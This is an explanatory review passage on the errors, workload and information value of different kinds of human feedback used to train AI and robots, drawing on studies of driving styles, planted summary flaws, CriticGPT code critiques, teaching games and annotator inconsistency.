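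Someone with a bad plan may carry it out perfectly and see nothing wrong. In the grid game, a short-sighted player might collect nearby points and run out of steps before reaching the corner with the 250-point bonus. A false belief can also lead to an error that the person doesn't notice. The person who described a random forest as a kind of woodland meant to write that, and would probably have given the same answer with an extra hour.

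Comparisons let people see the outcome, but this doesn't remove every planning error. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who gave too little weight to the later parts when comparing two finished paths. Even an algorithm that modeled this bias exactly could learn the goal well only within a limited range of short-sightedness, and that range was narrower than for demonstrations.

### Drivers who wanted a more cautious car

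People can also demonstrate a habit accurately without wanting a machine to copy it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, asked 15 students to drive in a simulator as they would on real roads. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulator drove in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one that generally kept a greater distance from other cars. The researchers didn't tell the students that one style was theirs, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to stop people recognising their own driving.

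On average, people gave their highest ratings to a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), but they often believed that it was their own. In each of the four driving tasks, 80% to 93% preferred the style that they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their actual style. People may have decided that a style was theirs because they liked it, so cause and effect are uncertain.

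People can reasonably want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, since a passenger has no control over what happens. The developer would be making the mistake by assuming that a record of how someone drives shows how they want to be driven. More recordings would describe the person's driving more precisely but wouldn't bring the developer any closer to knowing what that person wants.

The study is small, and some of its results are weaker evidence than they seem. Nine of the 15 people (60%) preferred another style to their own in at least one task. But someone who preferred their own style and mistakenly gave another the top rating 20% of the time would do so in at least one of four tasks with probability $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. The average shift towards caution is better evidence of a real difference, but it was significant in only two tasks, and in another people preferred a style slightly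 more aggressive than their own. People could choose from only four styles, so their ideal may not have been among them.

Later results differ on how general the finding is. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, found that only some drivers preferred a style like their own, while most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) cites nine earlier publications for the view that drivers generally prefer a car that drives as they do. Basu and colleagues' results could explain part of the conflict. If researchers ask people to describe their driving instead of measuring it, the description may match the style they like even when their driving doesn't.

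### Why more demonstrations may not reveal the goal

An algorithm that learns what someone wants from their actions also has to infer how well they are pursuing it. *Data for IRL*, a research post about inverse reinforcement learning, gives the example of a person who wants to arrive quickly but takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. If the algorithm assumes they know every road, it will infer that they like something along the long route.

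Suppose the long route takes 20 minutes and the shortcut takes 12. Here are three possible drivers:

| What the driver wants | What the driver knows | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| To arrive quickly | Both routes | Shortcut |
| To arrive quickly | Only the long route | Long route |
| To see the river | Both routes | Long route |

If the algorithm sees someone take the long route day after day, it can rule out the driver who knows both routes and is in a hurry. But it can't distinguish the hurried driver who doesn't know the shortcut from the one who likes the river. If each of them takes the long route 95% of the time, then a hundred trips by that route change the odds between the two explanations by a factor of

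$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.95}\right)^{100} = 1.$$

The hundred trips give the algorithm no information about which of the two it is observing. Random mistakes are easier to handle, because a hurried driver who knows both routes and sometimes takes a wrong turn will still use the shortcut on most days.

The usual noisy-choice model doesn't solve this problem. If each minute is worth one point and β is 1, a hurried driver who knows both routes would take the long one only about once in 3,000 trips. An algorithm built on the assumption that everyone knows both routes will therefore infer with near-certainty, from a single trip on the long route, that the driver has some reason to like it. That inference will be wrong if the driver didn't know about the shortcut.

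The problem can be stated more generally. Let $r$ be the person's goal and let $p$ be the way they turn a goal into actions, including their false beliefs and bad habits. The algorithm sees only the resulting behaviour,

$$\pi = p(r),$$

and many combinations of $p$ and $r$ produce the same $\pi$. In the extreme case, someone who always picks the best option according to $r$ behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option according to $-r$. Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, but the reason for rejecting it is an assumption about people, not anything in the data. Less extreme cases, such as the very short-sighted people in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, are harder to settle.

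Sometimes it isn't clear whether there is a mistake to correct. Suppose someone chooses a guaranteed 5 points over a 50% chance of 12, which is worth 6 on average. *Data for IRL* treats such risk aversion as irrational planning that an algorithm could mistake for a real preference. But the person may dislike risk and want a machine to avoid it too. The developer has to decide which parts of the behaviour reflect the person's goals and which are errors in pursuing them.

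A situation in which the explanations predict different behaviour can help tell them apart. A developer could tell the driver about the shortcut and see whether they switch to it. *Data for IRL* recommends observing people in many different contexts and using psychological models of how they make decisions. A comparison can also help if it shows both routes with their travel times. But the developer won't think to ask unless they suspect that the driver doesn't know about the shortcut.

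Comparisons can be ambiguous too. An annotator who always picks the longer summary may either like detail or wrongly believe that longer summaries are more accurate.

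## Written feedback: missed faults and invented faults

An annotator who always picks the longer summary could clear up the ambiguity by writing down her reason. If she writes "the longer one includes the load figures", the developer learns that she wants detail and can check whether the figures are right. Written feedback can give much more information than a click, but it can also be wrong in more ways, so it has no single error rate.

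### How a critique can go wrong

Suppose a summary of the bridge report has five real faults. It leaves out the one-year deadline, says that three bearings need replacing instead of two, misnames the bridge, gives the wrong inspection date, and makes the same point twice. An annotator writes four remarks. She correctly points out the missing deadline and the wrong number of bearings, but she also objects to the load figures, which are right, and complains about a hyphen.

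Recall is the share of real faults that a critique identifies, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. Precision is the share of remarks that identify a real fault, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. If the hyphen counts as a real fault, recall rises to 3 out of 6, or 50%, and precision rises to 3 out of 4, or 75%. Researchers therefore have to decide how to treat nitpicks, which are complaints that are true but trivial.

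Someone who writes down every doubt will find more faults and also invent more. The best balance depends on what each kind of mistake costs. For its AI code reviewers, OpenAI weighs the benefit of a correct remark against the cost of checking it and the cost of a false alarm. If a remark is correct with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$p \, C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - (1-p) \, C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

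Suppose checking a remark takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. A remark that would save an hour if correct is worth making when its chance of being correct is above 27%. The threshold rises to 80% for a remark that would save only ten minutes.

Feedback can also be correct and still fail because the model misreads it. If the annotator writes "too long", the model might delete the deadline from the text instead of the repetition. Poor results after training therefore don't show whether the annotator or the model made the mistake.

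Recall is the harder of the two to measure, because it requires a complete list of faults. Researchers can instead plant a fault and count how many people find it. They can also estimate the total number of faults from two independent reviewers. If one finds six faults, the other finds five, and three are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, so their recall is 60% and 50%. This estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. If some are obvious, both reviewers will find those, so the estimated total will be too low and recall will look better than it is.

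### Flaws planted in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked annotators to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. A language model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, sometimes deliberately including a flaw that was hard to notice. The annotators had no time limit and were told to spend long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. For half of the reviews, they had up to eight critiques from a language model to help them.

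| | Without help | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid (planted flaws) | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary (planted flaws) | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| AI-written summaries that received any criticism | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of AI-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Working alone, people missed almost three quarters of the planted flaws. They missed fewer with help, and the improvement is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. People would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary flaws, because nobody has tried to hide them.

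Precision hardly changed with help, but people wrote more critiques, so they also wrote more invalid ones. Calculated from the table, the rate was about 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without help and 0.39 with it. The person who wrote the flawed summary judged which critiques were valid, and they knew where the flaw was but may have been reluctant to accept other criticism of their work.

The lower ratings suggest that missed faults affect scores as well as written feedback, since people can't take into account a fault they don't notice. However, Saunders and colleagues checked the validity of critiques only for summaries with planted flaws, so misleading AI critiques could explain part of the drop in ratings for AI-written summaries.

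### Bugs in code

In 2022, people's critiques were still clearly more helpful than the model's. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found the reverse for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques, and compared it with the contractors who supplied feedback for ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique.

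Some of the bugs occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, where an earlier reviewer had found them, and contractors inserted the others. In one example, a function that should create several separate lists creates several references to the same list, so changing one changes them all. A comment that the function's name isn't very descriptive would be a nitpick.

Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They saw a description of the known bug and judged whether each critique mentioned it, missed any other serious problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem. The paper presents the results as bar charts, which give this order:

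| Reviewer | Inserted bugs found | Invented problems and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| People with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | More than people alone |
| CriticGPT alone | Most | More than people with CriticGPT |
| ChatGPT alone | More than people, fewer than CriticGPT | Most |

People thus caught the smallest share of bugs but made the fewest false or trivial complaints. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. For natural bugs, they preferred critiques people wrote with CriticGPT's help to those people wrote alone 60% of the time. These percentages compare whole critiques and don't measure how often individual remarks were correct.

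Neither set of bugs gives a typical error rate for people. A person had already found each of the natural bugs, so that set is missing bugs that people tend to overlook. The inserted bugs were harder and usually more serious. Contractors inserting them were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. This should have put the AI critics at a disadvantage, but CriticGPT had also trained on bugs of this kind.

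McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why people missed so much, in order of importance: they wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries, and some bugs were difficult. The difference in length complicates the comparison with CriticGPT, which commented on about four passages per program. If each remark independently has a 20% chance of identifying a particular bug, a critique with four remarks has a 59% chance of identifying it.

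Length also affects the figures for invented problems. The researchers counted critiques with at least one invented problem, not the share of remarks that were false, and a longer critique has more chances to contain one. Some of the difference between people and models may therefore come from how much they wrote. Comparing critiques with the same number of remarks would show how much of the difference is due to length.

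The ratings also contain errors. Contractors agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks, so the figures for missed bugs are more trustworthy than those for nitpicks.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so the results for the AI critics are mainly of historical interest. Whether people or AI report more faults can also depend on the task. In an audit of test problems for AI coding systems, OpenAI found that human reviewers were more likely than AI agents to call a problem broken. The audit doesn't show whether the agents missed real faults or the human reviewers reported faults that weren't there.

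### Faults in answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran a CriticGPT model on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers didn't involve code. When the model reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

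The 24% figure covers only the "flawless" answers in which the model reported a problem, so the share of all "flawless" answers with confirmed serious faults depends on how often it reported one. If the model reported problems in half of them, that share would be 12%. If it reported problems in a quarter, the share would be 6%, the same as without critiques.

The contractors who saw the critiques could also have believed false ones. OpenAI's research summary *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes mislabel answers after seeing an invented problem. A fairer test would give some reviewers real critiques and others plausible false ones, and measure how often people accept each.

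### Correct remarks that don't help

Researchers can use teaching games to study how feedback fails after the teacher gives it. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had 164 pairs of online workers play ten rounds of a game. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. Circles earned points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing, while colour determined how many points a circle or square earned or lost. The learner didn't know these rules, but the teacher could see what every object was worth. After each round, the teacher either sent the learner messages or demonstrated by playing the same round again.

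Some teachers could also see the shapes and colours on the learner's screen. Others saw only the values. The learners' average scores were:

| | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People whose teachers couldn't see the shapes and colours averaged 59, the same as people who played without a teacher, so these teachers' messages did not improve scores on average. The teachers often referred to places, as in "top left corner is the best". Such a message can be true and still not help in the next round, when the objects are different.

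People who could see the values while playing alone averaged 168, and the demonstrators did about as well. Their learners scored only about 100. Some of this gap comes from early rounds, before the learners had seen many demonstrations, but the learners also drew the wrong conclusions from good examples. Many came to favour circles of every colour. Only the learners who received messages from a teacher with the same view correctly weighted the most valuable combination of shape and colour. Words conveyed a more precise idea than demonstrations did, as long as both players could see what the words referred to.

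What a teacher chooses to write about also affects how much a correct message reveals. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, sorted the messages from 104 pairs in a similar game into three types:

| Type | Example | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "Keep it up excellent" | 63% |
| Description | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | 34% |
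| Instruction | "Top left would have been better" | 6% |

Some rounds contained more than one type of feedback. Instructions were rare, probably because describing the best route in words is harder than saying which objects are valuable. Teachers mostly described the objects at first and switched to praise as the learners improved.

An evaluation is easy to write but ambiguous. If the learner collects one object worth 9 points and another worth −2, "good job" is a fair comment on the total of 7. But an algorithm that applies the praise to every collected object will also give the bad one some credit. A description such as "squares are bad" avoids this problem, but a false description can mislead the learner about every square in later rounds.

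The researchers' algorithm first scored how positive each message was, then worked out which features would explain that score. "Top left would have been better" scored +17, the same as "Keep it up excellent", although it criticizes what the learner did. The algorithm avoided misreading it as praise by applying the positive score to the objects in the top left corner and not to those the learner had collected. A version that also made assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid performed nearly as well as human learners, and a more literal version did worse. How much a learner gets from written feedback therefore depends partly on how it infers what the teacher left unsaid.

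### Telling a robot what to change

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, compared written remarks with pairwise comparisons. Their system represents each robot movement as a list of numbers, $\phi$, and each remark as a change to those numbers, $\psi$. If someone watches a movement and writes "move farther from the stove", the system imagines an improved movement

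$$\hat\phi = \phi + \psi$$

and learns from the remark as if the person had chosen the imagined movement over the real one. It also learns from what the person did not write, by assuming that they would prefer this change to the changes that other remarks would have produced.

The system can misread a remark. In two simulated settings, the researchers tested it on pairs of movements with a sentence that correctly described how they differed. It matched the sentence to the right direction of change 85% and 83% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Suppose a person asks for the right change 90% of the time and the system then gets the direction right 85% of the time. The system will move in the right direction in

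$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 78\%$$

of cases, including a few in which the two mistakes cancel out. A developer who looked only at the final result might blame the person for all of the remaining 22%.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 written remarks and made 20 comparisons, and half the group started with the remarks. After every five answers, they rated the movement that the system currently ranked highest. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with written remarks (p < 0.05). In a survey afterwards, people's average scores for how well the robot learned and how much they trusted it were 23.9% higher with remarks than with comparisons.

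Giving a written remark took 11.3% less time than making a comparison, even including the typing, because people watched one movement instead of two. Nine of the ten people were satisfied with the time written remarks took, but only one was satisfied with the time comparisons took. Eight were satisfied with the convenience of comparisons and six with that of written remarks. Most people preferred written remarks overall.

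These results favour written remarks for this task, but they don't show that people made fewer mistakes in writing. Remarks could work better because they specify what to change, even if people are wrong more often when writing them. The researchers could have partly checked this by counting the remarks and choices that favoured moving the robot closer to the pan, which would have been clear errors because they had told everyone to keep it away.

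### Explanations as training data

A reward model may also learn less from a good explanation than from a plain choice. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* explained in writing why they preferred one chatbot reply to another. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to read two replies, write an explanation like the annotators', and then name the better reply. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model trained with the same set-up to give only the choice.

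The overall score is the average of four categories, which differ in how well the explanations worked:

| Category | With explanations | Choice only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 84.9 | 90.9 |
| Average | 88.1 | 90.0 |

Most of the deficit comes from mathematics and code. On difficult chat, which Wang and colleagues consider closest to what their annotators judged, the model with explanations did 2.2 points better, though this may be chance. The overall deficit may therefore reflect how well explanations of everyday replies transfer to other subjects more than the value of explanations in general. Using up to three explanations per pair instead of one also raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1.

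The experiment measures how useful the text was for training, not how often it was wrong. A model might struggle to learn even from accurate explanations, because it has to learn the annotators' wording as well as their judgment. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the reasons for a preference more effectively on its own than by following people's explanations. They add that a larger dataset or more structured explanations could change the result.

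Differences in wording can hide agreement about faults. Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh (2023), in *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks*, collected about 2,000 written corrections for learners of drawing, parking and body movements. They noticed that people varied more in how they phrased a correction than in which fault they mentioned. "Make your turn a bit later" and "Delay your turn a bit" give the same advice, but a model has to learn that they are equivalent. Adding paraphrases of each correction to the training data improved their model's performance on all three tasks.

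### Comparing written feedback with other formats

A fair comparison of error rates would require people to judge the same outputs, with the same known faults, both in writing and in another format. *Show or Tell?* comes closest, because its messages and demonstrations had to teach the same known values. But Sumers and colleagues measured how many points the learners earned, not how many messages were false. A learner could misunderstand true messages and score poorly.

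McAleese and colleagues also showed contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems. Only one solution in each pair passed the tests, and the contractors had 20 minutes to pick it without running the code. They did worse on harder problems, and AI critiques didn't help significantly. These results aren't directly comparable with how often people found inserted bugs, because the programs were different and the people looking for inserted bugs could run the code and take longer.

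Even with identical material, the raw error rates would need a correction for guessing. An annotator who doesn't notice a fault can't name it, but she still has a 50% chance of picking the better of two summaries. If she notices the fault with probability $d$ and otherwise guesses, she picks the better summary with probability

$$d + \frac{1-d}{2}.$$

In Saunders and colleagues' study, people found 27% of planted flaws without help. At that rate ($d = 0.27$), she would miss 73% of flaws in writing but choose the wrong summary only 37% of the time, even though her ability to notice faults is the same in both cases. The comparison would supply only about 0.05 bits, because the developer can't tell which choices were guesses. In practice, seeing a correct summary beside the flawed one might help her notice the difference, which would be a real advantage of comparing.

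An experiment could measure that advantage by planting one fault in each of several hundred summaries and randomly assigning people to write critiques, rate the flawed and correct versions separately, choose between the two versions, or write corrected summaries. Researchers could then count how often each group missed the planted fault and how often it reported a nonexistent fault or introduced a new one.

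Part of this analysis may already be possible, because Saunders and colleagues published both the critiques and the ratings that the same annotators gave to summaries with planted flaws. If annotators whose critiques missed a flaw rated the summary as highly as honest ones, the critiques and ratings probably failed for the same reason. If they rated it lower, they may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what.

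## Time, workload and unnatural questions

A format that produces few mistakes can still be a bad choice if it takes too long or tires people. Researchers measure both by timing people and asking how hard the task felt.

### How hard the task felt

NASA developed a questionnaire called the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) to measure the workload of people who operate machines. People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance. In the full version, they also say how much each of the six matters, which sets the weights for an overall score. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which they call the raw TLX.

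A low score means a light workload, so on the question about how well participants did, a low score means success. This is easy to misread. Maric, Zoric and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods*, suspect that some of their 24 participants answered that question the wrong way round, because the best grade in local schools is 5 and the worst is 1. On the 0-to-10 scale, someone who means 1 but enters 9 raises their average by 1.3 points.

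Participants in that study demonstrated a connect-the-dots drawing either by pushing a robot arm along the lines, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching, or by drawing with a handheld marker while cameras tracked its tip. Using the marker was about eight times faster, involved about half the workload, and produced more accurate lines. The workload of a demonstration, like its failure rate, therefore depends heavily on the interface. However, the researchers judged only the recorded lines, not how well a robot could reproduce them.

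Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared kinesthetic teaching with pairwise choices. Twelve people chose between simulated movements of a robot arm carrying a mug. Another twelve, in an earlier study by the same researchers, had guided a robot by hand. Their average workload scores were:

| | Choosing between movements | Guiding the arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
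| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Physical demand accounts for about two thirds of the gap in overall workload. Merker and colleagues found no evidence that choosing was harder mentally, but the groups were too small to rule it out. Judging by the published test statistics, the true difference in the last row could be from about 15 points in favour of choosing to 9 points against it. The two groups also took part in different studies, so they may have differed in more than the format.

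### Where "three times as long" comes from

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that written feedback takes annotators only three times as long as a comparison. The figure comes from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), in which experienced annotators worked on short summaries of Reddit posts. They took an average of 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write feedback on one, and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary.

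These averages leave out every answer that took less than 20 seconds or more than seven minutes. The lower limit probably removed mostly quick comparisons and the upper limit mostly slow writing, so the true ratio may be higher than three. But some of the longest times were probably breaks, which the researchers were right to exclude.

The ratio doesn't carry over to other tasks. In Yang and colleagues' robot study, writing a remark was slightly faster than comparing. The annotators in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) needed a median of 82 seconds to judge a story together with feedback on it and write a comment of their own. Their comments averaged only 57 characters. By contrast, McAleese and colleagues' contractors typically spent about 50 minutes criticising a program.

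Writing a whole answer can also take far longer than writing one of the Reddit summaries. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) cites an earlier project in which people spent about 15 minutes writing each answer. The paper's own annotators marked errors in existing answers, which took much less time.

### Information per minute

Dividing the information in an answer by the time it takes combines errors and effort in one number. If an answer supplies $I$ bits, the rate is

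$$\frac{I}{t_{\text{reading}} + t_{\text{answering}}}.$$

The Reddit study provides both numbers for comparisons. Its annotators agreed with the researchers 81% of the time, so their error rate was 19% if the researchers were always right. They agreed with one another 70% of the time, which implies an error rate of 18% if they erred independently. Both agreement rates come from only ten posts. At an error rate of 19%, the formula from the theory section gives 0.30 bits per comparison, or 0.29 bits per minute.

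The study doesn't report an error rate for written feedback, so a calculation needs assumptions. Suppose that each summary of the bridge report has exactly one fault, and that four faults are equally likely: the deadline is missing, the number of bearings is wrong, the bridge has the wrong name, or the text repeats itself. The annotator names one fault, and when she is wrong she is equally likely to name any of the other three. With an error rate of $e$, her remark supplies

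$$2 - H(e) - e \log_2 3$$

bits, where $H(e)$ is the uncertainty about whether she is right.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the error rates, has no prior opinion about which summary is better or which fault is present, and interprets every remark correctly. It takes the answers to be independent and uses the times from the Reddit study. The most doubtful assumption is that a bit of information about which summary is better is worth as much as a bit about what is wrong with one. A developer who needs to fix a fault may have little use for knowing which summary is better.

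| Situation | Comparison, bits per minute | Written remark, bits per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong 19% of the time | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Comparisons wrong 19%, remarks wrong 30% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Both wrong 30% of the time | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Comparisons wrong 19%, remarks wrong 30%, and 20 extra minutes of reading per answer | 0.014 | 0.028 |

Comparisons move ahead of remarks if only the remarks get worse. If both get worse, remarks stay ahead because they lose only 36% of their information, while comparisons lose 60%. Comparisons lose more because 70% accuracy isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, but is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four faults.

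In the last row, the annotator has to read the twelve-page report before each answer. Both formats take more than 20 minutes, so the two extra minutes for writing hardly matter, and the remark is ahead despite its higher error rate. The remark is ahead whenever the extra reading takes more than 43 seconds per answer, so comparisons are ahead again if the annotator reads the report once and then answers 28 or more questions about it.

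The result also depends on how specific the remarks are. In the Reddit study, 77% of the feedback was about missing content, 16% about accuracy, 5% about coherence and 2% about something else. If faults occur in those proportions, a remark that named only the kind of fault would supply about one bit of information, even if it were always right. Saying exactly what was missing would supply more. Writing an ideal summary took 7% longer than writing feedback, so by this measure the summary is worthwhile only if it supplies at least 7% more information.

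Average times also hide differences between pairs. Chaudhari and colleagues note that annotators can spend a long time comparing two replies of similar quality. People also make the most mistakes on these near-ties, so the slowest comparisons tend to be the least informative.

### Answers without a settled opinion

Annotators do things that people rarely do in daily life. People who teach a child or a new colleague demonstrate what to do and object when something goes wrong, but they don't score isolated clips from 1 to 10 or choose between two long essays on a subject they have never thought about. Annotators' answers to such questions may reflect the wording and layout more than what they already think or value.

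Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this case in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* with two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. People sometimes answer without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. At other times they construct a preference on the spot from whatever happens to stand out.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once in PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled preference.

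These numbers don't show how often people lack an opinion, because the researchers examined only inconsistent scores. The classification also depends largely on the subject. The researchers classified a large change in the score for a greeting as a non-attitude, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about greetings, but they usually classified a large change on a controversial question as a constructed preference. The greeting's score may have changed because the annotator compared it with different replies each time.

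In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for requests with the same meaning but different wording. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor a score of 100 and the other version a 0. But these percentages come from only three pairs of requests, which the researchers themselves judged to be equivalent.

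Less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't only random noise. But the scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

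Inattention could also explain some of the inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that even people who pass attention checks are inconsistent. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another. They are mainly concerned with abstract or value-laden judgments, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

### Whether natural behaviour is better evidence

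In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert agrees that people's preferences drift while they label data and that every interface shapes their answers. Lambert still defends comparisons because people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write the better one. If so, asking people to write answers instead of comparing them could lead to more mistakes, even though writing is the more natural task.

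In an online discussion about keeping humans involved in decisions about AI, Bridgers says that people define what human values are but can still report them inaccurately when they are short of time, have the wrong incentives or are given a poor measure. A badly designed question is therefore one of several sources of error, and a developer can improve it.

Natural behaviour can also mislead a developer, as it did in Basu and colleagues' simulator, where drivers on average preferred a more cautious style than their own. Asking them to choose between two recorded drives, though artificial, could have revealed this preference.

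Merker and colleagues tested whether an artificial question can also be easier. Their twelve participants helped a robot learn to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. In some rounds, the robot first told them which of these goals it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. Every participant also did rounds in which they saw the two movements without an explanation.

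The explanations lowered people's overall workload (p = 0.002) and made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002). They also improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001), which the researchers could check because they had set the goals. Because the same people tried both versions, this is better evidence than the comparison with kinesthetic teaching. The robot always named the right goal in the study, but on a real task it might direct people's attention to the wrong one.

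An easier question can also leave out something people want to express. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named goal over the others, and another preferred to balance the goals without guidance. If a person considers only how close the mug is to the laptop, her answer can't show how much spilled coffee she would accept to keep them apart.

Specific questions may help with text too. The annotators in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* agreed more about particular kinds of error, such as incorrect facts or missing information, than about which of two answers was better. The researchers attribute this to more concrete definitions. People rarely label errors by category in everyday life, so even an unnatural question can get consistent answers, though these aren't necessarily correct.

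Familiarity seems to help with physical tasks. In Maric and colleagues' study, drawing with a marker was faster and more accurate than pushing a robot arm, probably because everyone has practised drawing. A developer who wants demonstrations can often let people use skills they already have. People may have no equally familiar way to give judgments about chatbot replies.

### Feedback that users give unprompted

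Users may also complain to an AI system, thank it or rephrase a question without being asked for feedback. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that comparisons suit paid annotators but not people using a real product, who naturally respond in their own words. They also mention an earlier project that used people's interactions with machine-translated titles on eBay to infer which translations they preferred.

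This kind of feedback avoids unnatural questions, but it can be hard to interpret. A shopper may click on a product because it is cheap, regardless of how good the translation is. A user may rephrase a question because the reply was bad or because they noticed the question was unclear. Comments can also be vague, like much of the praise in Sumers and colleagues' teaching games.

Spontaneous feedback can also misrepresent quality because most users say nothing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are bad, 20% of the users who get a bad reply complain, and 2% of the others say thank you. The developer receives 20 complaints and 18 thanks. More than half of the feedback is negative, although 90% of the replies were good. Collecting more conversations wouldn't correct this bias.

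Some products ask for a small amount of feedback instead. Lambert's examples are thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and ChatGPT showing a user two replies side by side. Buttons make responding easier, but users still decide whether to press them. To estimate how often spontaneous feedback is wrong, researchers would need to check a random sample of conversations, including those in which the user didn't react.

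### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm assumes

Developers usually try to make their algorithms fit the way people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm. In their main game, a vehicle loses a point for every move and gains a point for every coin and 50 points for reaching a goal. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the clip they preferred from each pair.

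An algorithm could assume that people add up the points in each clip, or that they judge how good the decisions were. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, while another makes three moves straight towards the goal but doesn't reach it. The first clip has more points (−1 against −3), but the second contains better decisions, because the first vehicle will need six extra moves to finish. If the algorithm assumes the wrong rule, it will draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible choice.

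The researchers tried several ways to make people follow one rule or the other. In each case, they tested whether people's answers fitted the rule better than those of a group without the intervention:

| Intervention | People per group | Adding up points | Judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant number for each clip | 39–43 | better fit (p < 0.01) | better fit (p < 0.01) |
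| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | better fit (p < 0.01) | better fit (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching them in one game and testing them in another | 10 | better fit (p < 0.01) | no clear difference |
| Changing only the question | 9 | better fit (p < 0.05) | no significant difference |

For the last intervention, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random events, new wording again had no significant effect in the intended direction. One question significantly shifted people towards a rule other than the intended one.

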